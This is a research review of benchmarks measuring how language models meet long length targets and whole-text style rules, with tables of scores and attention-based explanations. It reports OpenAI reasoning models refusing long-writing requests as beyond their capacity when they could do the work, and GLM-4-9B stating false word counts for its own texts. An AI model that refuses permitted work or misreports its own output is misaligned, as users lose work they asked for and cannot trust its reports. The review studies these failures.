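A text can miss its word count even if every sentence in it is correct. If the forty sections of the example report average 170 words instead of 200, the report ends at 6,800 words, 400 short of the minimum. The shortfall builds up from the start, but the failure is certain only at the end. A writer who noticed it halfway could still reach 7,200 words by averaging 190 words in the remaining twenty sections. But that requires a running count, and a model has no built-in counter for its own words. An omitted section is even harder to notice, because every section on the page may be fine.

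A violation rate per section is therefore a poor measure of compliance with these constraints. Researchers instead compare complete outputs with what the prompt requested, usually at many lengths.

### Word targets from 16 to 8,192

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on length alone. Its 360 tasks covered question answering, summarizing, reasoning and creative writing, half in English and half in Chinese. It combined each task with ten target lengths and three wordings ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 prompts. The target lengths doubled from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters for Chinese.

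Their basic measure is the Length Deviation (LD), from which they calculate a Length Score. For an exact target:

- LD = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested
- Length Score = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the text is too short
- Length Score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if the text is too long

If the example report had an exact target of 8,000 words, a 7,200-word version would score 61, an 8,800-word version 82, and a 4,000-word version 8. The penalty is larger for short texts because a user can cut surplus words more easily than write missing ones. A text scores 100 if it stays within an "at most" limit or reaches an "at least" minimum. One of the paper's worked examples gives a text 50% over its target a score of 22.3, but the formula gives 36.8. The example fits a factor of 3 instead of 2, but this matters little for long targets because most models fall short of them.

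The table shows the scores of five models for the longest exact targets. o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, had the best average over all ten targets, at 75.4. Only two other models averaged 60 or more.

| Model | 1,024 words | 2,048 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
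| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Models begin to fail at different lengths. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 collapsed between 1,024 and 2,048 words, o3-mini collapsed between 4,096 and 8,192, and Claude declined slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst at 1,024 words, mostly because it wrote too much.

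GPT-4o missed the three longest targets by 43%, 70% and 86% on average, but the length of its texts barely changed. Nearly all of these misses were shortfalls, so its texts ran to about 1,170, 1,230 and 1,150 words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote between 1,300 and 1,450 words for the same three targets. Both models had a habitual length, and their scores fell because the targets grew further beyond it. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the end token became less probable as the requested length rose to 2,048 words, but this pattern did not hold at longer targets.

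### Habit or inability

The wording of the request made a large difference to the length of o3-mini's output. When told to write exactly 8,192 words, it missed the target by 66% on average, but when told to write at least 8,192, it fell only 12% short. So it was able to write texts close to that length.

Many failures on the exact target were refusals. Zhang and colleagues searched the outputs for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". They counted a flagged output as a direct refusal if it was under 100 words and as a refusal with an attempt if it was longer. Both were rare for targets up to 1,024 words, but at 8,192 words they together made up more than 10% of outputs on average, and nearly half for o3-mini and o1-mini. o3-mini mostly refused outright, while o1-mini tended to begin the text and offer to continue it later. The count of refusals with an attempt may be too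 high, because a character in a long story can say "I'm sorry".

Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training taught OpenAI's models to refuse requests for long outputs. Safety training can't be the whole cause of short outputs, because the four base models they tested, which had only learned to predict text, also fell short. When asked for 8,192 words, these models averaged between 567 and 1,090, and some refused. But they needed sample replies in the prompt to show them the task, and short samples may have encouraged short answers.

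An experiment with outlines gives better evidence that models could write more. Zhang and colleagues wrote outlines by hand, similar to a book's table of contents, and used them to prompt four models for creative texts of 8,192 words. The models' Length Scores rose from 2–12 to 67–76. The comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier scores also cover summaries, on which most models did worst. But GPT-4o mini's earlier average was 1.7, and creative tasks made up a third of the total, so its score on those alone was at most about 5. With an outline, it scored 71.9.

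### Counting words

When Zhang and colleagues had models state their own word count at the end of a reply, the stated count was usually closer to the target than the real one. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number even when its text was far from that length. Models with more accurate counts also tended to come closer to their targets, which is consistent with poor counting causing missed targets but doesn't prove it.

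Reasoning before the reply helped only partly. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to expand a five-sentence story about a day at the beach to exactly 1,024 words. It produced 5,910 words of reasoning, including drafts and sentence-by-sentence counts, and concluded that the total was exactly right, but the story it delivered had 1,088 words. It had counted the opening sentence, "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", as ten words instead of nine. Many users would accept an error of 6%, but the reasoning was more than five times as long as the story. At 8,192 words, the same method would need a lot of reasoning, and Claude wrote an outline instead.

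Zhang and colleagues also told models to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most models spaced the markers fairly evenly through to the end of their texts. This is some evidence that models don't generally follow instructions less closely later in a text, but evenly spaced markers could still be the wrong distance apart, and the texts were often much shorter than requested.

### Claimed output limits

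The maximum output length that developers state for these models is a software cap, and a model may stop before reaching it. Zhang and colleagues tested how close models come by asking for at least 32,768 words, or for about as many as the cap allowed if it was lower. They removed outputs padded with repetition. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target in the longest tenth of their outputs. Only two, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, reached it in the longest quarter. Qwen2.5-72B had an easier target, because its cap was 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. Most of the models that failed stopped far below their caps, so the software had not cut them off.

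None of the sixteen models tested scored above 30 when asked for exactly 16,384 or 32,768 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 16,384, where it wrote about 11,000 words, 33% short of the target. At 32,768 it wrote about 9,500 words, 71% short.

### Quality at longer requests

A model could meet a length target by padding, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each model's replies to a random sample of 200 English prompts with exact length targets. GPT-4o was told to ignore length and score relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, and breadth and depth. Most models' quality scores peaked when the prompt requested 512 or 1,024 words, then fell by less than one point out of ten. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, returned to their peak scores at 8,192 words. The scores of two models trained specifically for long texts fell by more than a point, and o3-mini's relevance score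 fell from 8.6 at 4,096 words to 3.9 at 8,192 because of its refusals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that following a length instruction does not generally harm quality. For some models, however, the quality scores are for texts of a different length from the one requested. GPT-4o matched its peak quality score when asked for 8,192 words, but the judge was rating texts of roughly 1,150 words, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4o writes texts of 8,000 words. Among the texts that did exceed 8,192 words, many from open models were meaningless repetition and scored badly. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of story writing, separates quality from length more strictly, as its judges never see the requested length and a formula scores length adherence.

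### Stories of a hundred chapters

A single output per prompt can't show whether a model stops at the same point every time. *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this with a benchmark called VOLTBench, which sends each prompt to the model five times. The prompts ask for between 5 and 500 sections, in English or Chinese. Some are for stories, diaries, dialogues or the floors of a building, and others are for structured material such as Python functions or company records. The main measures of length are:

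- Length Standard Deviation: the spread in the length of the five outputs, in words
- Length Variation Coefficient: that spread divided by the mean length
- Mean Length Accuracy: 100% minus the percentage by which the mean length misses the target, with a minimum of zero

Another measure is the spread in the number of sections. The table shows results for a 100-chapter story. The accuracy scores imply a target of 20,000 words, or 200 per chapter. LongWriter-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 trained for long texts.

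| Model | Chapters written (spread) | Mean words | Words per chapter | Mean Length Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 (0.0) | 176 | 88 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 (1.3) | 1,198 | 277 | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 (1.4) | 959 | 137 | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 (1.7) | 1,854 | 90 | 9.3% |
| Mamba-7B | 40.8 (41.7) | 1,291 | 32 | 6.5% |
| LongWriter-8B | 45.0 (21.4) | 6,320 | 140 | 31.6% |

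The outputs were too short mostly because the models left out whole chapters. DeepSeek-R1 wrote only about four chapters, although those exceeded the required length. Mamba-7B was the exception, writing many chapters of a few sentences each.

A small spread can mean that a model failed the same way every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest variation because it always stopped after two chapters. The figures also come from fewer outputs than the design suggests. Before rounding, the averages for the two DeepSeek models were 4.33 and 20.67, which are possible for three whole numbers but not for five.

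The spreads still help show how models stop. If a model had the same small chance of ending the story after every chapter, the spread would be about as large as the mean. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 21 chapters, so its spread would have been about 20, but it was 1.7. On this prompt, its chance of stopping must have been low at first and risen steeply around the twentieth chapter, so the rate of this kind of failure, at least, does depend on position.

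### Premature stopping and section skipping

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* reports that models failed about half of the requests for up to 50 sections, and that every model failed beyond 50. This may conflict with another of its results, in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.8% on a library of 100 Python functions. The paper defines this score as correct functions divided by required functions, so either the model wrote nearly the whole library or the score actually counts only the functions it wrote.

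The most common failure was stopping too early. A model asked for 40 sections might end after ten, sometimes with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful," even though the prompt had explicitly told it not to stop before the last section. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote two short chapters, stopped mid-sentence in the third, and then invented a user message asking for more detail about the creatures in the story.

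The paper attributes these early stops to context overflow, in which the text grows so long that the prompt no longer fits in the model's input. This is implausible for outputs of 1,000 words, since the same paper notes that current models can handle inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. Its analysis of the models' attention to the prompt suggests a different cause. Its remedy, which blocks the end token until the last section, also produced far longer stories, so the models were able to write past the point where they had stopped.

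In section skipping, the model jumps ahead to a later section. Qwen2.5-7B wrote chapters 1 to 10 of a story, went straight to chapter 40, in which the heroine looks back on her life, and then added the closing marker that the prompt required. A programmatic checker that looked only for the last chapter or the marker would pass this text, although 29 chapters are missing. A checker that compared each heading with the previous one would catch the jump.

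*On Stable Long-Form Generation* may mislabel both of these examples as responses to a diary prompt. It treats the switch to fiction as a further failure, but both texts begin with a title line from the benchmark's story prompt that is not in its diary prompt. If the label is wrong, the models wrote the right kind of text, and their only failure was leaving most of it out.

A third example shows why word counts alone can mislead, since repeated text also counts toward the target length. The model wrote eighteen normal chapters, became ungrammatical in the next two, and then repeated phrases such as "greatly esteemed" endlessly.

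### Unwritten text or broken rules

VOLTBench prompts also require about a fifth of the sections, chosen at random, to each begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword and keep to a given theme. According to *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, most models did well with 5 to 50 sections, but LongWriter-8B failed at every length. With 500 sections, 100 of them constrained, no model got more than 40 of the constrained sections right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B got fewer right than they had with 200 sections.

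The paper describes this as a profound inability to follow instructions deep into a long text. But unwritten sections count as failures, as they do in LongGenBench's STIC-2 metric. A model that wrote 40% of the text and followed every instruction in it would therefore score the same as one that wrote all 500 sections and followed 40% of the instructions.

The fall between 200 and 500 sections is harder to explain by early stopping alone. If a model always stops after 100 sections, about 20 of those will have constraints whether the user asked for 200 sections or 500, so the number of correct ones should level off. For it to drop, the model must either follow the instructions less well or write fewer sections when asked for more. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, o3-mini did write less when asked for a longer output, averaging roughly 2,800 words when the target was exactly 8,192 and about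 300 when it was 16,384. Publishing how many constrained sections each model wrote and how many it got right would settle the question.

### Newer models and upper limits

None of the models in these two benchmarks is newer than mid-2025. There don't seem to be comparable results for 2026 models with exact targets of many thousands of words. Some newer work doesn't test the lengths at which the older models failed. *LARFT* (2026), a method for training models to follow length instructions, reuses the tasks of Zhang and colleagues but only with targets under 4,000 words, because its base models can't produce longer outputs.

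The usual length of model outputs seems to have risen a great deal. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), essays by GPT-4o mini averaged about 28,000 characters and essays by GPT-5 about 313,000, or roughly 50,000 words. The study had models write its stories in twenty parts. If it obtained the essays in a similar way, these figures are totals over several parts, not the length of an uninterrupted text. The figures also don't show whether GPT-5 can meet a length target.

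As models write more, they become more likely to exceed a word limit. Most of the 2025 models easily stayed within long limits. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 100 on "at most 8,192 words" because they never wrote close to that much. The models that exceeded long limits were mainly those trained to write long outputs, such as LongWriter-8B, which overran a 2,048-word limit by 65% on average.

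*MA-Bench* (October 2026) tested current models on operational planning. The models wrote planning briefs with a cap of 3,000 words, and software cut off anything beyond it. The table shows the briefs' lengths before the cut, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Average words | Range | Briefs that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326–6,940 | 30 of 30 |
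| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846–7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101–3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146–2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,111 | 1,794–2,296 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 1,638–2,569 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482–2,668 | 0 of 30 |

The overruns count as violations only if the prompts mentioned the cap, and they very probably did. Without the cap, the briefs were longer, averaging 7,084 words for GPT-6 Astra and 5,898 for GPT-5.4. Cutting the briefs afterwards wouldn't have changed their original length, so the capped prompts must have included an instruction to write less. Claude Fable 5.1's low average is misleading because the provider's content filter ended nine of its briefs early.

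In *MA-Bench*, more reasoning did not help Gemini 3.8 Flash, the least compliant model, stay within the length cap. It exceeded the cap in all 30 briefs at both low and high effort, and its average length rose to 5,453 words at high effort. The OpenAI models stayed well under the cap at every effort setting.

These results show that some 2026 models can easily write 6,000 to 8,000 words, which few 2025 models managed even when told to, but that not all newer models keep to a limit. An overrun is itself a late violation, and if software then cuts the text at the limit, the output can break other constraints too. An average brief by Gemini 3.8 Flash would lose more than two fifths of its text, including any required section at the end.

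## Style rules and prohibitions that cover the whole text

A report can have the right length and every required section and still break a style rule. Rules such as "no bulleted lists" or "formal tone throughout" usually cover the whole text, so one lapse anywhere breaks them. If the user instead bans bullets only in section 12 of a 40-section report, the model has to follow the rule for only about 200 words.

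*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites results for another such rule, that no line of computer code may exceed 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, followed it in 97% and 99% of cases when it was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% when there were five other style rules. Kutomanov points out that such figures can't separate the model's limits from the task's difficulty, because all the rules constrain the same text and each makes the others harder to meet.

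A wider scope should make prohibitions harder to follow but required items easier to include. For example, a model told to use the word "tournament" at least three times can do so more easily in 8,000 words than in 200, because it has more places to put the word.

Rules on tone are also less clear-cut than a ban on bullets, because researchers have to decide how large a lapse must be to count. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a scoring guide in which a response that starts in the requested style and then reverts is only a partial match. A response with one sentence in the wrong register, such as a casual remark in a formal text, still counts as a full match, although a user who asked for a formal tone throughout might consider it a violation.

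### Scoped and global constraints in LIFT-Bench

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues at the AI company AI21 Labs released in October 2026, tests current models on both kinds of scope. In each of its 784 tasks, the model must write a document on a topic from Wikipedia's list of vital articles. Most tasks include an outline, and each constraint applies to one section of it. In one example, a document about the ice hockey world championships has three sections, and the section on history must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other 180 tasks, which Goldstein and colleagues call flat, have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response.

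Code checks the constraints on language, capital letters, emoji and keywords. A judge (Gemma 4 31B) rates compliance with the constraints on content, tables, lists and code samples from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass. The score for a flat task is the share of constraints met. For a task with an outline, this share makes up 90% of the score, and the other 10% depends on whether the model reproduced the outline and put text under each heading.

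The tasks form ten splits. Eight combine short or long outlines with four levels of constraint density ("few", "some", "many" and "numerous"), and two are flat. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models and had each write eight documents per task. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | All outlined tasks | All flat tasks | Short outlines, most constraints | Long outlines, most constraints |
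|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The strongest models met nearly all the constraints on single sections but did much worse on global ones. No model scored above 0.85 on either flat split. GPT-5.5 ranked first among the nine main models on outlined tasks but fifth on flat ones. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was the only one in the table to do better on flat tasks than on outlined ones.

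### Longer outlines

With the most constraints, GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on short outlines and 0.91 on long ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.82 on short outlines and 0.87 on long ones. Each split has only 66 or 85 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The short and long tasks are also not quite comparable, because the software that generated them discarded 34% of the test topics for long outlines when some step failed, but only 15% for short ones, and the remaining topics may be easier to write about.

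"Long" here means an outline with about nine sections that have content, and "short" means one with about four. Goldstein and colleagues report the number of constraints per task but not the number of words the models wrote. They give lengths only for experiments with LIFT-Train, the companion training set, where a small model's answers had a median length of 389 to 534 words. Frontier models probably wrote more, but nothing suggests that their documents came close to 8,000 words. The results show that strong models can handle about twice as many sections with little or no loss, but not whether a model still follows a rule after 6,000 words.

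The same data could show whether adherence falls from the first section to the last, since every constraint in an outlined task has a known place. But Goldstein and colleagues analyze failures by the number and type of constraints instead of by section order.

They measured whether constraints in one section affect another. They compared sections that had the same number of constraints but came from documents with different constraint densities, then fitted a line to the scores. For each step up in density elsewhere in the document, a section's score fell by about 0.4 percentage points for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5 for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5 nano. Over the three steps from "few" to "numerous", the drop is about 1 point for Kimi K3 and 16 for GPT-5 nano.

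For the best models, then, a constraint on one section hardly affects the others, but in weaker models a section can fail partly because of rules that don't apply to it. These estimates are rough. Claude Fable 5, for example, lost 3.5 points per step with short outlines and none with long ones.

### Whether scope explains the gap

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that global constraints are the hardest kind. The number of constraints doesn't explain the lower scores on flat tasks, which have at most ten, while outlined tasks have up to 80. Among tasks with ten or fewer constraints, every model except Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower on the flat ones. GPT-5 nano's higher overall average on flat tasks is therefore probably due to the larger number of constraints in its outlined tasks.

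The number of constraints on each piece of text doesn't seem to explain why scores are lower on flat tasks than on outlined ones. Ten constraints spread over four sections average only two or three per section, while in a flat task all ten apply to the same text. But tasks in the easier flat split have only two to six constraints, and a section in an outlined task can also have up to six. GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.71 on that flat split, compared with above 0.9 on even the densest outlined splits. It scored 0.72 on the other flat split, which allows up to ten constraints.

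Rules that cover the whole text could score lower because they must be followed in every section, but this doesn't fit all the results. If GPT-5.5 followed a rule in each section with an independent probability of 96%, it would follow it throughout an eight-section text 72% of the time, which is close to its flat score. The same calculation predicts 66% for Kimi K3, which scored 0.84. Many flat constraints also don't have to be followed in every section. A requirement to discuss a certain subject or use a keyword a few times can be met in one place, so a wider scope should make it easier.

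There is another reason to doubt that occasional lapses are the whole explanation. Flat tasks have about as many judged constraints as code-checked ones. Even if GPT-5.5 met every judged constraint, a score of 0.71 would mean it failed more than half of the code-checked ones. These include simple rules on emoji and keywords, which it mostly follows when they apply to one section.

Some of these failures may come from how the tasks differ in other ways:

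- The prompts for outlined tasks list each section's constraints as bullets under its name, while the flat prompts run all the constraints together in a paragraph.
- In outlined tasks, code extracts the relevant section before checking it. In flat tasks, it checks the whole response, including any opening remark. If the rule is to write in capitals, a first line such as "Here is your document" could fail an otherwise correct text.
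- The constraints are not the same. The software generated those for flat tasks separately, without an outline.

The judge also read the whole response in flat tasks. This probably didn't lower the scores, because judges passed too many responses when they read complete documents in a separate comparison by Goldstein and colleagues.

A fairer test would use the same outline, wording and checker for two versions of a task, one banning a word in a single section and the other banning it in every section. Researchers could then compare how often the model used the word in the section where both versions ban it. Part of the software for this exists, since Goldstein and colleagues wrote a bulleted format for flat prompts but did not use it in the released tasks.

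LIFT-Bench also has no rules on tone or bans on lists. Its closest equivalents are forbidden keywords and requirements to write in a certain language or in capitals. Goldstein and colleagues' full breakdown by type covers only outlined tasks, so it doesn't show which global rules the models broke.

Other tests suggest that models are not especially prone to breaking prohibitions when they have more to do. In Vasileva's short texts, each added constraint reduced the pass rate for structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, about twice as much as the rate for rules on words and letters, relative to their initial rates. She attributes the steepest declines to constraints that a model must keep track of as it writes. A ban on a letter applies to every word, yet she lists it among three constraints that were unaffected by added ones. Another passage in her paper gives a partly different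 list. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to solve a second task while following a rule on form. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, but compliance with requirements for the end of the answer fell by up to 50%.

If these results carry over to long texts, a ban on bullets may be easier to follow than a rule that every fifth section needs a table, even though the ban applies in more places. A model that is already writing paragraphs can comply with the ban by continuing, but to follow the table rule it has to switch to a table in every fifth section.

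### Where lapses in style occur

Late drift in style is less well measured than missing sections. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* could count omissions even in very long texts because the headings show which sections were skipped. No comparable study of 2026 models seems to report where a single long text first breaks a ban on bullets or a rule on tone.

Research on answers in the wrong language comes close, because software can identify the language of each line. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) counts a response as correct only if every line is in the user's language. *TLPO* (2026) reports the share of responses without a lapse and the share of words in the right script. One wrong word in every long report would reduce the first figure to zero and barely change the second. Neither figure shows whether the wrong word came at the beginning or the end.

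*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) examines the exact points where a response switches language, but it mainly reports pass rates for each language, not where in the text the switches occur. Llama 3 8B often switched, mostly into English, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did, so this lapse is avoidable in models of that size.

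Tests of banned words mostly use short texts. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B produced an acceptable description 34% of the time when it wasn't told which words were forbidden and 91.2% of the time when the prompt banned them. With the ban in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b succeeded 72.2% of the time without reasoning and 97.4% of the time with reasoning. Its only remaining violations with reasoning were other forms of the banned words, so a checker also needs a rule about other forms, such as "crises" when "crisis" is banned.

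*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that models were more likely to use a forbidden word if they would have been likely to use it without the ban. It tested single-word prompts, so it has no data on whether position in a text matters. But if the same is true of long reports, the risk of a violation will vary with the subject of each section. A ban on "crisis" would most likely be broken in a section on bank failures, wherever that section comes.

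### Changes of style in long stories

Some evidence on where style errors occur in long outputs comes from fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to look for contradictions in the results. One of their five categories covers changes in narrative perspective, tone and style. These changes depart from the story's own style rather than from a rule in the prompt, but a switch from "she" to "I" is the same kind of error as breaking a ban on the first person.

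Such changes were very rare in the strongest models. GPT-5 had 0.003 errors of this category per 10,000 words, or about five in nearly 2,000 stories. But the checker missed many style errors, finding only 70 of the 200 that Li and colleagues planted in other stories. The two professional novelists they hired found 18 on average. A gradual shift from formal to casual prose would probably be harder to detect, because no two neighboring passages clearly conflict.

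Changes of perspective came early, on average 12% of the way into the story. The averages for the six other types of error in the same table were between 34% and 49%. This is some evidence against the idea that style errors mainly come late, but the figures are odd because the conflicting passage comes, on average, before the passage it contradicts (12.2% versus 13.7%), although Li and colleagues meant to treat the earlier passage as the standard. The table also leaves out changes of tone and style, which are closer to what a user means when asking for a formal tone throughout.

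A judge that reads a whole story may also misrepresent where errors occur. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), when a judge reads 50,000 or 100,000 words at once, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story. If the judge misses more of the late errors, the average position of the errors it reports will be too early. To compare stories of different lengths, the study inserts a marker near the end and has the judge report only contradictions that appear after it, using everything before it as evidence.

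### Standing rules in conversations and code

Researchers have better data on the effect of position in conversations and programming sessions, where the text comes in separate pieces. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that adherence to even a single constraint declined as conversations grew longer. Kutomanov puts the drop at just over 11% across 50 turns but notes that the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers, an error as large as the drop itself. Conversations also differ from a single report because the user keeps adding messages.

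McMillan's programming sessions, in which the agent followed a rule about comments less reliably with each function it wrote, have the same limitation. But he makes a distinction that also applies to reports. If the agent breaks the rule from the start, it may never have received the instruction, and the remedy is to fix the prompt or the way the software loads it. If the agent follows the rule at first and then stops, it did receive the instruction, so something must have weakened the instruction's effect during the session. The number of functions written predicted compliance better than the time elapsed or the number of turns, which suggests that the amount of output matters more than how long the session lasts.

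### One rule checked at every position

Kutomanov's own experiment offers the most detailed data on position within a single output. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, meaningless texts of 20 to 10,240 words and a table of 1 to 256 replacement rules. The model had to reproduce the text, replacing each word listed in the table with its substitute. Each rule therefore applied throughout the output, and code could check every required replacement. The 2,958 requests required 642,430 replacements in total.

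Accuracy was steady at the beginning of the answer and then fell. Well past the turning point, the odds of a correct replacement fell by about 93% each time the position doubled. If accuracy was 99.9% at some point in this range, it would be 98.6% twice as far into the text, 83% four times as far and 25% eight times as far. This decline is much steeper than the one McMillan measured, although the tasks have little in common.

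Longer texts also had more errors near the beginning. Doubling the total length cut the odds of a correct replacement there by roughly 75% to 83%, while it made almost no difference deep in the text. A task's length can therefore cause errors before the model has written much. But the model had to read a text as long as the one it wrote, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a long request from that of a long answer.

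Because the text is meaningless, its subject can't make the rules harder to follow in one part than in another. This avoids the problem that recommendations, which invite bullets, usually come last. But it also makes the task unlike normal writing, since the model has to look up many arbitrary replacements instead of maintaining a tone. The accuracy figures include replacements made after earlier mistakes, so they don't give the rate of first violations. They also describe one small model from 2024, which the models in LIFT-Bench have since surpassed.

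## Why models lose instructions as they write

In Kutomanov's experiment, GPT-4o mini made more errors further into its output, although the table of replacement rules stayed in its input throughout. A ban on bullets is likewise still in the input when a model writes section 31. An explanation of late violations therefore has to show why the same instructions have less effect later on, or what outweighs them.

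Researchers have proposed four main causes. The prompt may get less weight as the text grows, training may have taught the model to finish early, the model may copy its own earlier mistakes, or it may lose count of what it has written. Trying a remedy aimed at one of these causes also helps test that explanation.

### Attention to the prompt

Most large language models are transformers. To compute the next token, a transformer calculates a score for every token so far and converts the scores into *attention weights*, which determine how much each token contributes. The conversion, called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

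weight of token j = e^(score of j) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far)

The model does this in many parallel units, called heads, and in dozens of successive layers, so each new token involves hundreds of sets of weights.

Because the attention weights add up to 1, new text dilutes the prompt. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and all scores are equal. After 900 tokens of output, the prompt has 10% of the total weight, and after 9,900 it has 1%. To still have 10% at that point, the prompt's tokens would need scores about 2.4 points higher than the rest, and this advantage would have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives its own formula for the dilution and cites a 2025 proposal by Nakanishi to multiply the scores by a factor that also grows logarithmically with length.

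Distance may matter too. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) measured attention scores before softmax, where dilution cannot affect them. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B, the scores for an important earlier reasoning step fell steadily as the distance to that step grew. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a lower score reduces a token's weight only if the scores of competing tokens don't fall as much. The measurements also come from each model's last attention layer and concern reasoning steps, not instructions.

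*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites work by Du and colleagues (2025) in which models did worse on longer inputs even when the extra tokens were whitespace or the researchers had masked them. A model can't attend to masked tokens, so they take no share of its attention weights. Dilution therefore can't be the only reason that models do worse on long inputs.

Showing that lower attention to an instruction causes late violations is harder. A ban on bullets needs to affect only the few tokens where a list could begin, and the model could attend to the ban more at those tokens than elsewhere. The ban also works indirectly, because after thirty sections of plain paragraphs the model is more likely to write another.

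Attention may also fade too early to explain late violations. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) measured attention over distances of 5 to 100 tokens in four models. In all four, attention fell exponentially and then leveled off, though at different rates. If attention to a prompt followed the same curve, most of the loss would occur within the first section, and something else would have to explain a violation in section 31. However, measurements that stop at 100 tokens can't rule out a second decline much later.

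### Attention traces in long texts

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* tracked attention to the constraints while models wrote. It marked the prompt tokens that state a constraint, such as the number of sections, and called this set C. For each new token t, it calculated:

- a(j, l, t) = the attention weight on prompt token j in layer l, averaged over the heads
- α(l, t) = the sum of a(j, l, t) over the tokens in C ÷ the number of tokens in C
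- ᾱ(t) = the average of α(l, t) over the layers

The published traces plot attention to the constraints, ᾱ(t), for two models that had to write a diary with 40 sections. In both, attention peaked at the start of each new section. In Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks continued for about 1,500 tokens, during which the diary was well structured. Attention then dropped to almost zero and the model repeated itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, the regular peaks were followed by an abnormally large one near token 750, after which the model skipped from an early section to the last.

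According to the study, these patterns are correlational, and training data, among other things, may also contribute. The failures may also have caused the patterns. A model stuck in a loop starts no new sections, so its trace would have no peaks even if it could still use the prompt normally. When the study's remedy, a method called GLoBo, forced the model to write each heading, a peak appeared at the start of all 40 sections, over nearly 6,000 tokens. This result supports that explanation because it suggests that headings at least partly cause the peaks.

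The spike in attention near token 750 also counts against the idea that models stop attending to the constraints, because it came just before the model went wrong. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* suggests that the model took a shortcut to the final section. The model presumably had to take the number 40 from the prompt to write that section's heading, so the spike may simply be part of the shortcut.

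The study also measured how similar the model's internal state remained to its state at token 100, where 1 means no change in direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity fell to 0.51 at 4,000 tokens and 0.30 at 5,000. With GLoBo, it stayed near 0.68. The study attributes the model's failure on long texts to this drop, but drift at 5,000 tokens can't explain why the unmodified model stopped after an average of 445 words, or about 600 tokens, when asked for a 100-chapter story. At 500 tokens, the similarities for the two versions were almost the same, at 0.883 and 0.887.

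*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) proposes tracking similar signals token by token. It also tracks entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, because persistently low entropy accompanies repetition. Its attention signal is the average weight on the prompt in the last layer. Dilution lowers this average in any long text, so a drop alone would not mean that something had gone wrong.

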